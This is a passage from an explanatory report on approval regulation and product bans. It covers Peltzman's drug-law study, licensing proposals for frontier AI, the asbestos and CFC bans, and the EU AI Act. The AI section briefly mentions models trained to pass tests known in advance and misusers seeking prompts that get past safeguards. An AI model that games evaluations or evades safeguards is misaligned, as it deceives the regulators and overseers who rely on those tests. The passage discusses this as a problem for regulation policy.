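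Losing these drugs would not matter if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had fooled buyers before 1962, demand for new drugs would have dropped as buyers gained experience of them, for which he allowed four years. New compounds from 1960–62 accounted for an average of 8.3 per cent of prescriptions in their categories one year after launch, and the same share after four years. Their prices had fallen only slightly relative to older drugs. He concluded that buyers had wasted little money on useless drugs.

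He then estimated the costs and benefits as of 1970. Patients lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never reached them, and another $50 million from weaker price competition. But they saved only about $56 million by avoiding ineffective drugs, even on a pessimistic reading of expert opinion. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their drug purchases. In terms of the lemons model, this implies that the FDA had set its standard far too high.

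Peltzman's data are also evidence against the idea that certification raises demand, though he recognised in a footnote that approval might make new drugs more attractive to buyers. New compounds' average share of prescriptions in their categories one year after launch fell from 8.3 per cent before the 1962 amendments to 3.9 per cent after them, and their price premium over older drugs shrank. The amendments therefore did not visibly increase confidence in new drugs. But the FDA was already vetting drugs for safety before 1962, so this comparison cannot show what would happen without any approval.

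The study's weakest part is its assumption that buyers learn within four years. A drug also keeps its market share if doctors never discover that it doesn't work. Peltzman did find that 16 drugs that American Medical Association experts had doubted lost an average of 12.9 per cent of their market share a year, which suggests that doctors learned something. But the 1962 law also led to a review of the drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938, and by 1984 the agency had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective, many of which doctors had been prescribing for more than a decade.

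Both findings could be right, because they mostly concern different drugs. Peltzman's main estimate covers new compounds, but before 1962 firms also introduced about 298 other new drugs a year, mostly combinations of existing ingredients. The association's experts were especially critical of combinations, and Peltzman did not rule out that the law had helped the people who bought them. The law may well have removed many useless combinations from the market and also kept some valuable new compounds from patients.

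The size of that second cost is uncertain. Peltzman's forecast rests on only fifteen annual observations, and it would overstate the law's effect if useful compounds had become harder to find anyway. He also leaves drug safety to a separate paper. Still, the cost is real, and officials have little reason to weigh it properly. If they approve a dangerous drug, its victims can testify to Congress. If they delay a good one, or if the cost of trials discourages a firm from developing it, the patients who would have recovered never find out. Carpenter (2014), in *Accounting for Financial Innovation and Borrower Confidence in Financial Rule Making*, proposes that cost-benefit studies of new rules count both lost innovation and changes in public confidence, so that one calculation would cover both Peltzman's argument and his own.

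### An FDA for AI

Several people have proposed a similar system for frontier AI models. In 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before release, and Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, also called for a licensing regime. China already requires registration before a company offers a chatbot to the public. In 2026 the American government came close to licensing frontier models in practice, though it had no law like the one for drugs.

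*Certified Safe* sets out a detailed procedure, borrowed mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. It would cover any model that a developer plans to train with more than some large amount of computation. The developer would need permission before training, and would have to estimate the model's capabilities and show how it will protect the weights from theft. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the finished model only if the regulator accepted the results, and monitoring would continue after release.

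Requiring evidence in stages, as regulators do for medicines, would also work well for AI. A developer can test a model on its own machines, then with a few hundred outside testers, and then with the public, and a regulator could demand evidence before each step. The power to block a sale would also be useful, because the developer knows much more about its model than officials do and would have to share that knowledge in order to sell. Few companies would have to apply at first, since the most capable models already cost more than $100 million to train in 2024.

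Aviation also shows how a veto can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency had relied on Boeing's own engineers to do much of the safety assessment and did not fully understand the flight-control software involved in the crashes. An AI regulator with fewer experts than the companies it oversees could easily end up in the same position.

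In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that a simple version of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define and its harms are deeply uncertain and may spread. They hope that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, will reduce these difficulties.

One difficulty is that frontier models have no agreed endpoint. A regulator can judge whether a blood-pressure pill works by measuring blood pressure, but no single measurement shows that a chatbot is safe. Testing whether it helps a novice grow a dangerous virus would reveal little about whether it helps a thief break into a bank. *Certified Safe* calls demonstrating safety perhaps the most troubling problem. Nobody has a complete list of safety requirements, and each requirement needs a reliable experiment to test it.

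Even with a good list, tests could misjudge the danger of an AI product in ways that drug trials mostly avoid. A drug trial measures how a pill affects patients who resemble its future users. But people who want to misuse a chatbot will search for the rare prompt that gets past its safeguards, so its average behaviour may be a poor measure of the danger. Developers could also train a model to pass tests that they know in advance. *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) models a regulator whose experiments are unbiased and whose results nobody can anticipate, conditions that current AI tests are far from meeting.

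Unlike a pill, an AI model also changes after release, as developers retrain it and connect it to new tools. Requiring a new approval for every change would delay urgent security fixes, but requiring none would soon leave people using a model that nobody had approved. The FDA has faced this problem with medical software, and since 2022 American law has let makers get advance approval for changes described in a plan. This works when a maker can predict what a change will do, which is much harder for a general-purpose model.

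The most important difference between medicines and AI products is who gets hurt. A patient who takes a pill bears most of the risk herself and can weigh it against her illness. But when a criminal uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the harm falls on people who didn't buy it, and he may be satisfied with its quality. The case for a veto here has to rest on harm to bystanders, as it does for Pigou's smoky factory. The lemons argument does not justify one, because the buyer needs no protection. Approval might still give honest customers more confidence, but that would be a side benefit.

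A model can also do harm before anyone sells it. Someone can steal the weights as soon as training ends, or the developer can use the model internally. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes requiring permission before training, although it acknowledges that a company could still secretly use an unapproved model internally.

Finally, the regulator would have to decide which models need approval. Every new drug does, but applying that rule to AI would cover thousands of harmless models, so *Certified Safe* uses a computation threshold to pick out the most capable. Such a threshold could quickly go out of date. The paper gives the example of Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters. By late 2023, a model with only 7 billion outperformed it on a standard test. To keep catching models of a given ability, the regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, and a rule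 for a few rich companies would gradually extend to many small ones. The costs Peltzman described would then grow, because small firms are the least able to pay for years of testing.

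## Asbestos and ozone-depleting chemicals: two bans compared

Unlike a new medicine, a chemical already on the American market is legal until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restricts it, and the agency must justify the restriction. The EPA banned almost all asbestos products in 1989, lost most of the ban in court in 1991, and prohibited the last known uses of newly imported asbestos only in 2024. Over roughly the same period, governments ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

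### How the 1989 asbestos ban failed

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat and corrosion, so manufacturers put it in insulation, brake linings, cement pipes and roof shingles. People who breathe its dust can develop lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs) or asbestosis (scarring of the lungs).

The EPA started work on asbestos in 1979 under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a general statute on industrial chemicals. It reviewed more than a hundred studies and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. Its July 1989 rule was to ban asbestos in floor materials, roofing felt and clothing in 1990, in most brakes in 1993, and in pipes, shingles and the remaining brakes in 1996. The agency expected the rule to save 202 lives, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved later, at a cost of $450–800 million.

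Asbestos companies sued, and a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, threw out most of the rule. Judge Jerry Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, relied heavily on one phrase in the statute. Congress had told the EPA to act against any "unreasonable risk" from a chemical, but "using the least burdensome requirements". It had also listed the measures available, which included bans, limits on quantity, warning labels, record-keeping and notices to buyers. Smith read the list as a ladder with a total ban on the top rung, and he required the EPA to climb it in order:

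1. The agency decides how much risk is acceptable, which may be more than zero.
2. It takes the mildest measure and works out the costs and benefits.
3. If that measure leaves too much risk, it does the same for the next one up.
4. It may ban the product only after showing that nothing milder would be enough.

The EPA had compared only two scenarios, one with no new regulation and one with no asbestos manufacture. It considered five versions of a ban, but they differed only in their dates. It dismissed labels and stricter workplace rules without calculating what they would achieve, because it believed that no exposure was safe.

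The estimated benefit of a ban can depend heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose asbestos brakes would cause 100 deaths and better ventilation in factories and garages would prevent 90 of them. A ban would save 100 lives compared with doing nothing but only 10 compared with ventilation, and regulators would have to justify all the extra expense of a ban by those 10. The companies claimed that stricter controls could cut workplace exposure from brakes by as much as 90 per cent.

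The burden of proof made the EPA's task even harder. Courts reviewing an American regulation often ask only whether it is "arbitrary and capricious". For this statute Congress had chosen a stricter test, "substantial evidence", and Smith held that the agency carried a heavier burden for a ban than for a milder rule. He also refused to let the agency argue that workplace rules would fail because the government would enforce them badly, since he thought the remedy for that was better enforcement. That principle is sound for a court, but it rules out one of the best practical reasons for a ban. Inspectors can check whether a factory uses asbestos at all more easily than whether its workers breathe too much of it.

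Smith then turned to the cost of each life saved, using the EPA's own estimates for the thirteen years to 2000:

| Product banned | Lives saved | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.6 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | about 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
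| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

In a footnote, he pointed out that Americans could expect more than a dozen deaths from swallowed toothpicks over the same thirteen years, more than twice as many as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would prevent, at a cost of $250 million.

These figures probably make the ban look worse than it was, because they leave out the lives it would have saved after 2000. Without the ban, a twenty-year-old who started work in 1991 would have faced another thirty years of exposure after that date. The EPA called these later lives "unquantified benefits" and used them to defend the ban's high costs. Smith rejected this argument because an agency could justify any cost by leaving enough benefits uncounted. He was right about the method, but the EPA's failure to count those benefits also understated the case for its own rule by an unknown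 amount.

The case for banning asbestos brakes was much stronger. The brake ban accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the EPA hoped to prevent, at a comparatively low cost, and Smith wrote that he would have been tempted to uphold it if the companies had disputed only those figures. It failed partly because the substitutes might also be dangerous. Engineers commissioned by the EPA were unsure whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would be safe on older cars, and one of them expected extra road deaths to outnumber the lives saved. The agency had not estimated those deaths. It also had not weighed the cancer risk from the plastic and iron pipes that would replace asbestos ones, even though it conceded that making plastic pipe might be as dangerous as making asbestos pipe.

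A few parts of the rule survived, so the EPA could still ban any new use of asbestos and products that companies had stopped making before July 1989, such as some asbestos papers.

### Did the wording keep asbestos legal?

There is much truth in the usual explanation that asbestos, a known carcinogen, stayed on sale because the law required the "least burdensome" regulation. The EPA had spent ten years comparing a ban with no ban, and the court now wanted a separate calculation for each product and each less restrictive option. The agency never reissued the ban. The European Union and dozens of other countries banned asbestos altogether, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025), so the American result cannot have followed from the science alone.

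But the statute's wording explains only part of the outcome. The court also faulted the EPA for introducing new exposure estimates after its hearings had closed, when companies had no chance to contest them. Those estimates raised the expected benefits by more than a third, and adding them so late would have been a serious defect under almost any statute. The court sent the rule back for more work and came close to telling the EPA how to save the ban on asbestos brakes in new cars, most of which already had asbestos-free disc brakes. The EPA chose not to try again, which was understandable.

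Asbestos largely left the American market anyway. Between 1971 and 1991 the workplace safety regulator cut the limit on airborne fibres from 12 per cubic centimetre to 0.2. Injured workers also sued, and the workers' compensation lawyer Jon Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, traces the modern wave of lawsuits to a 1973 decision by the same Fifth Circuit in favour of an insulation worker. By 2024 American use of raw asbestos was less than 0.1 per cent of its early-1970s peak. No one has separated the effects of lawsuits, workplace limits and public fear, but together they removed far more asbestos from commerce than the surviving parts of the 1989 rule did.

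Congress rewrote the statute in 2016 and deleted the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA must now first decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, the agency must restrict the chemical "to the extent necessary" to remove that risk. It considers costs and alternatives only when choosing among restrictions.

EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) was the first asbestos ban under the new wording. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, was the only type companies still imported. The main remaining users were eight plants, owned by three firms, that made chlorine and caustic soda by passing electricity through salt water and used an asbestos screen to keep the two products apart. The rule also covered brake parts and gaskets. The EPA treated a risk as unreasonable if it meant more than one extra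 cancer per 10,000 workers or per million consumers. It judged each use separately, and cleared the brakes on the Super Guppy, a NASA cargo plane, because the measured exposure was low enough.

Converting the eight plants would take about $3 billion of investment. Since the firms were gradually converting anyway, the EPA estimated that the rule's net effect would range from a saving of $1 million a year to a cost of $43 million a year, depending on the price of caustic soda and the discount rate. It valued the cancer prevention it could quantify at only $3,000 to $6,000 a year. It also expected benefits it had not counted, such as fewer cases of asbestosis, and cleaner air because newer plants would use less electricity. Even so, the rule would have been very unlikely to survive the reasoning of 1991, and the change of wording gave the EPA the confidence to issue it.

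It is less clear whether the courts agree. In June 2025 the Trump administration told the Fifth Circuit that parts of the ban might go too far and that it planned to take about 30 months to rewrite them. It dropped the plan the following month after an outcry (Star Tribune, *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban*, 2025) and defended the rule. Chemical companies argued that the ban was too strict, while a union and several health groups argued that it was too weak. On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed all their challenges. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), Judge Kurt Engelhardt found that none of them had shown standing, which required proof that the rule had injured them or was about to. The chemical associations had addressed standing in barely two sentences of their opening brief.

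The ban stands, but no court has approved it. Two months earlier, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, another panel of the same court had struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, also issued under the amended statute. According to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA*, the judges stressed that the statute is not meant to eliminate all risk, and they faulted the agency for failing to assess alternatives properly. Their reasoning closely resembles the 1991 decision, and National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* suggests that the new ruling could disrupt chemical regulation as badly. The asbestos rule avoids one of the faults the judges found, because the EPA assessed each use of asbestos separately instead of making a single finding for the whole chemical. Still, removing two words from the statute seems to have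 changed what the agency will attempt more than what this court expects it to prove.

The 2024 ban also leaves most of the danger in place. The EPA links asbestos to more than 40,000 American deaths a year, largely from exposure decades ago. In product law terms, the ban is closer to a withdrawal than a recall, because it stops new supply but does not deal with the asbestos already in walls, roofs and pipes. The EPA is assessing that asbestos separately.

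### How the Montreal Protocol works

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sunlight that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam, were destroying it. CFCs are so stable that they reach the ozone layer intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks off chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

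The first version of the Montreal Protocol was fairly modest. Richer countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Poorer countries had until 1999 to freeze their use, 2005 to cut it by 50 per cent, 2007 to cut it by 85 per cent and 2010 to end it. The treaty exempted a few essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, and CFCs that a factory uses up in making other chemicals.

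Officials cannot easily measure how much gas escapes from millions of refrigerators, so the protocol limits production and what it calls consumption:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Each chemical has a weight based on how much ozone it destroys. CFC-11, used to make foam, has a weight of 1, and CFC-113, a cleaning solvent, has a weight of 0.8. A country that used 1,000 tonnes of the first and 500 of the second would have a total of 1,400 units. A 50 per cent cut would leave it 700 units, which it could use for 700 tonnes of CFC-11, 875 tonnes of CFC-113 or a mixture. Countries could therefore make the cheapest cuts first. The EPA applied the same idea to companies by giving each American producer and importer tradable allowances based on its business in 1986. A firm that could switch early could sell its unused allowances to one that could not.

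The hardest problem was countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. If only half the world stopped making CFCs, factories could move to the other half. The protocol therefore forbade parties to buy CFCs from non-parties, and later to sell to them. It also restricted trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat of these trade restrictions was central to the protocol's success. Once most large markets had joined, a country outside would have had few customers.

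Threats alone would have been unfair to countries that had caused little of the damage and were just beginning to buy refrigerators. In 1990 the richer parties set up the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of switching, such as the new equipment a refrigerator factory needs to use a different gas. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member state eventually ratified it.

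The Montreal Protocol has an unusual procedure for tightening limits on chemicals it already covers. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, but the parties can tighten existing limits through an "adjustment". If they cannot reach consensus, they can pass one by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the richer countries and a majority of the poorer ones. The new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to approve it. The parties used this procedure to bring the end of CFCs forward from 2000 to 1996 as the evidence of damage grew worse.

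In 2023 the UN Environment Programme reported that countries had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol banned. The UN's scientific panel expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### A ban that created a market

DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had looked for substitutes in the late 1970s. According to Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the chemical industry largely gave up the search around 1980, when new regulation began to look unlikely. The most promising substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and no refrigerator maker would pay more while CFCs were legal.

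The protocol removed that obstacle. A company that built a factory for a new refrigerant now knew that cheaper CFCs would disappear from the market on a fixed date. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it and its competitors invested heavily in replacements. Electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or redesign the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. The market for expensive substitutes would hardly have existed if the protocol had not closed the market for CFCs.

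The EPA had made the same argument for asbestos in 1989, predicting that a ban would lead to good substitutes. Smith accepted that this can happen but wanted a stronger case for banning a product before substitutes existed. The ozone case gives some support to his concern about what replaces a banned product. One group of replacements, HCFCs, still damaged the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs, and the parties later had to phase them out too. Another group, HFCs, did not damage the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed to cut those as well. Governments could deal with each problem because the protocol let them revisit the list every year, whereas the EPA had tried to settle every asbestos product in a single rule.

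### Smugglers and secret factories

The staggered phase-out dates made smuggling profitable. After 1995 American companies could no longer make CFCs for ordinary uses, but factories in China and India could do so legally until 2010, and Russia missed its own deadline. Tens of millions of American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. Congress had also taxed the gas, at $5.35 a pound in 1995, so smuggling in a 30-pound cylinder avoided about $160 in tax. Some smugglers labelled new gas as recycled gas, which was chemically identical and legal to import. Others declared that their shipments were only passing through the United States, then sold them there.

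Rough estimates put the illegal trade in the mid-1990s at about 20,000 tonnes a year worldwide, only about 2 per cent of the more than one million tonnes the world used in 1986. In 1997 the parties agreed that every country should license imports and exports, which allowed officials to compare one country's records with another's. Demand also fell as old cars were scrapped.

A more serious violation came to light in 2018. Stephen Montzka of the American government's atmospheric research agency and colleagues reported it in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. Their method relies on simple bookkeeping:

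emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total

The atmosphere held about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the early 2010s, and sunlight destroys about a fiftieth of it, or 110,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by only 55,000 tonnes in a year, then emissions that year must have been roughly 55,000 tonnes. Some emissions were expected, because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades, but they should have been shrinking.

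Measurements from remote stations showed that the concentration of CFC-11 fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then declined about half as fast. Changes in air movement, which affect how fast the gas reaches the stratosphere, might account for part of the slowdown. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by about 50 per cent, which suggests a new source in the north, because air takes around a year to mix across the equator. After allowing for the weather, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. They thought the increase was too large to have come from leaking foam, and that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again, most likely in eastern Asia.

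Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues narrowed the search for the source of the emissions in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They used frequent measurements from the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When polluted air arrived, the CFC-11 reading jumped, and computer models of the wind showed where that air had been over the previous days. From thousands of readings, they worked out which pattern of emissions best explained the jumps. They concluded that eastern mainland China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

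This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest might also have come from China, from areas beyond the two stations' range, or from other regions with no station nearby. The measurements could not identify who was responsible, so investigators had to find out on the ground. In *Blowing It* (2018), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

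China increased its inspections, and the emissions fell quickly. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions in 2019 were about 52,000 tonnes, roughly a quarter below their recent level and close to the average for 2008–2012. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level. The timing suggests exposure and enforcement worked, though the violation had gone on for about five years before anyone published evidence. Some of the illegal gas is still in the foam and will leak out for decades.

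### Why one ban worked better

The American government had much clearer authority over CFCs than over asbestos. In 1990 Congress wrote the CFC phase-out into the Clean Air Act, naming the chemicals and setting the dates, so the EPA did not have to prove in court that labels or workplace rules would fail. For asbestos, Congress had given the agency a general power and required it to justify each use. A broad statute lets officials act on dangers that legislators never thought of, but judges decide how much proof the officials need.

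The case for the ozone ban was also easier to make. Barrett reports that in 1988 the EPA estimated the protocol's cost to the United States at about $21 billion and its benefits at more than $3.5 trillion, mostly from skin-cancer deaths avoided. That calculation counted people who would live well into the twenty-second century, while the asbestos calculation covered only thirteen years. A longer period would have strengthened the case for banning asbestos too, but it would not have saved the ban on shingles.

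Substitutes made less difference than one might expect. In 1987 many uses of CFCs had no good replacement, while asbestos-free brakes were already standard on most new cars. It helped the CFC ban that a handful of chemical companies made most of the world's supply and could expect to sell the replacements. The costs of an asbestos ban fell on mines and on makers of pipes, shingles and gaskets, many of whom had nothing else to sell. By 2024 only three firms still processed raw asbestos in the United States, and they were already switching away from it. Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the industry dropped part of its lawsuit in May 2026 because the affected companies were already complying with the requirement at issue.

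The two chemicals differ most in how easily officials can detect a violation, which affects practical capacity, the second of the four premises a ban needs. A few dozen stations can detect a secret CFC factory from hundreds of miles away, because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere and has no natural source. Asbestos can't be detected this way. The EPA estimated that about 1,800 sets of asbestos brakes might still enter the United States each year, but it could not identify any company that imported, sold or fitted them.

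## The European Union's AI Act: one law that opens a market and closes it to some products

In 1999 the European Union decided to end the remaining uses of asbestos by amending a directive that harmonised its members' rules on selling dangerous substances. It adopted the AI Act in 2024, mainly under the same kind of power to regulate its internal market. The Act forbids a few uses of AI and sets conditions for many others. A company that meets the conditions can sell its product in all 27 member states.

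### Banning products with a market-making power

The Union may legislate only where its treaties allow it. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. The Act's first article therefore begins with the aim "to improve the functioning of the internal market" (text from the AI law archive of ETO, a Georgetown research group).

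Suppose a Portuguese firm sells software that ranks job applicants. If France required an outside audit, Germany wanted a different set of tests and Italy banned such software, the firm would have to build separate versions or sell only in Portugal. The Act sets the same rules across the EU, and national governments may not add their own conditions on matters it covers unless it allows them to.

The Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, has had to decide when the Union can use its power to build a market to ban something. In 2000 the court annulled a directive against nearly all tobacco advertising. It held that the treaty gave no general power to regulate the market, and that forbidding advertisements on parasols and ashtrays did nothing to help trade. But in 2004 it upheld a directive that banned the sale of snus, a tobacco that people place under the lip, in every member state except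 Sweden. Member states had begun to adopt different rules on such products, and the judges held that harmonising those rules could mean prohibiting a product permanently.

Unlike Congress's power over copyright, the Union's power to create a single market for a product can include the power to ban it. Legislators must show that national rules obstruct trade or probably will. That test concerns trade, so the danger of a product is not enough by itself to bring it under Article 114. (The Act's limits on some police uses of biometric data, such as face scans, rest on a separate treaty article about data protection.)

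Under Article 2, the Act also applies to foreign companies that place an AI system or general-purpose model on the Union's market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### From standards to the CE mark

European product law follows much the same pattern for toys, lifts and medical devices, and the Act extends it to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The Portuguese firm's hiring software is one of these, and it would go through five steps:

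1. The Act sets requirements in general terms. The firm must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and let a person oversee the system.
2. Private standards bodies turn these requirements into technical detail. Once the Union's Official Journal lists a standard, officials presume that a firm which follows it complies with the matching part of the law. The firm may choose another method, but then it has to show that the method works.
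3. The firm carries out a *conformity assessment*, a check of the product against the requirements. It may do this itself for hiring software. For many medical devices, an independent testing organisation has to take part.
4. The firm signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the two letters printed on most European chargers and toys. Other member states must then admit the product.
5. National inspectors watch the market. They can demand documents, test the software and order the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it. If no other government and no Commission official objects within three months, the remaining member states must act against it too.

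So for most listed uses, no official sees the evidence before the product goes on sale, and the CE mark is the maker's own claim that it followed the law. This system costs much less than drug approval but is much easier to abuse. It depends on inspectors who can tell a good file from a bad one, and on standards precise enough for them to do so.

### What Article 5 bans

Article 5 has applied since February 2025. Most of its prohibitions cover "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of a system, so they bind sellers as well as users. The original list had eight entries, each with a limiting condition:

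| Practice | Limiting condition | Example outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | It must distort behaviour and cause "significant harm", or be reasonably likely to | An advert that talks someone into a slightly dearer phone |
| Exploiting age, disability or poverty | The same test of harm | Ordinary toy advertising |
| Social scoring | The resulting treatment must be disproportionate, unjustified or unrelated to the original behaviour | A credit score based on repayments |
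| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | The prediction must rest "solely" on profiling or personality | Software that helps police assess verified facts about a suspect |
| Building face databases | The firm must use "untargeted scraping" of the internet or CCTV | Collecting pictures of one missing person |
| Reading emotions | Only at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions | Reading a customer's tone of voice |
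| Sorting people by biometric data | The system must deduce race, politics, religion, sexuality or a few similar traits | Sorting photographs by eye colour |
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Police may use it to find certain victims, stop grave threats and locate suspects in serious crimes | Searching recorded footage |

A call centre could therefore buy software that detects anger in callers' voices, but it could not use the same software on its own staff.

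The AI Act's bans cover practices rather than particular technologies, so a developer can't escape one by altering a program that still does the forbidden thing, the way makers of synthetic drugs can by altering a banned molecule. This makes inspection harder. Inspectors can detect lead paint with a chemical test, but to identify a banned emotion reader they need to know what an employer does with it.

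Article 5's list of prohibited practices does not mention a model's general abilities, so it does not ban a frontier model for being able to help someone design a virus or break into a hospital's computers, whatever the model's test results. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models is a more relevant precedent for banning dangerous models.

The penalties for breaking Article 5 are the Act's heaviest, at up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. There is little sign that anyone has paid them. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), a weak source, reported no formal enforcement action over prohibited practices by the middle of the year. Companies may have dropped the banned products in advance, or regulators may not have looked hard for them. Legislators have since lengthened the list of banned practices to ten, with bans from 2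 December 2026 on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

### The high-risk rules arrive late

The rules for hiring software and other high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force less than a week earlier and postponed them. Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 (a 16-month delay) for most high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit, and 2 August 2028 (a 12-month delay) for AI built into regulated products.

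The main reason was that the standards were not ready. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the European Commission, the Union's executive, had proposed starting the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around these, and the standards committees now have a deadline. But if the committees miss it, firms will face broad legal duties with no agreed way to meet them, which is the problem the delay was supposed to solve.

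The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that software used only for convenience or performance is no longer a "safety component", unless its failure would endanger people. For example, the high-risk rules would cover a program that stops lift doors closing on a passenger, but not one that only shortens waiting times.

The delay will also have a lasting effect, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the maker later changes their design significantly. Another 16 months of sales therefore means more hiring software that may never have to comply.

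### Which models face the strictest rules

The chapter on general-purpose models kept its timetable. In guidelines that PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* summarises, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses *systemic risk*, which brings extra duties. Engineers often estimate the figure with a simple formula:

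operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Developers train a model on tokens, which are short pieces of text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the higher threshold. Training it on twice as much text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold, although the model might be only slightly more capable. The threshold matters less than a fixed limit would, because a developer can argue that a model above it is harmless, and the Commission can classify a model below it as risky.

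All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers the Commission has in mind. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that publishing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but few of today's strongest models are that old.

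A developer can release even the most powerful model without permission. The Commission has to find a problem and act on it, so its role is more like that of the American chemicals regulator than the American medicines regulator.

### From a letter to a recall

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Its powers run roughly in this order:

1. *Request for information.* Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's documents and anything else it needs to judge compliance. It must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for a false answer. A panel of up to 60 independent scientists can also ask it to send such a request if a third of them agree, as Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.
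2. *Evaluation.* If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the Commission can test the model or appoint independent experts to do it.
3. *Measures.* Article 93 allows it to request that the developer obey its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It may first hold talks with the developer, and can make any promises from those talks binding.
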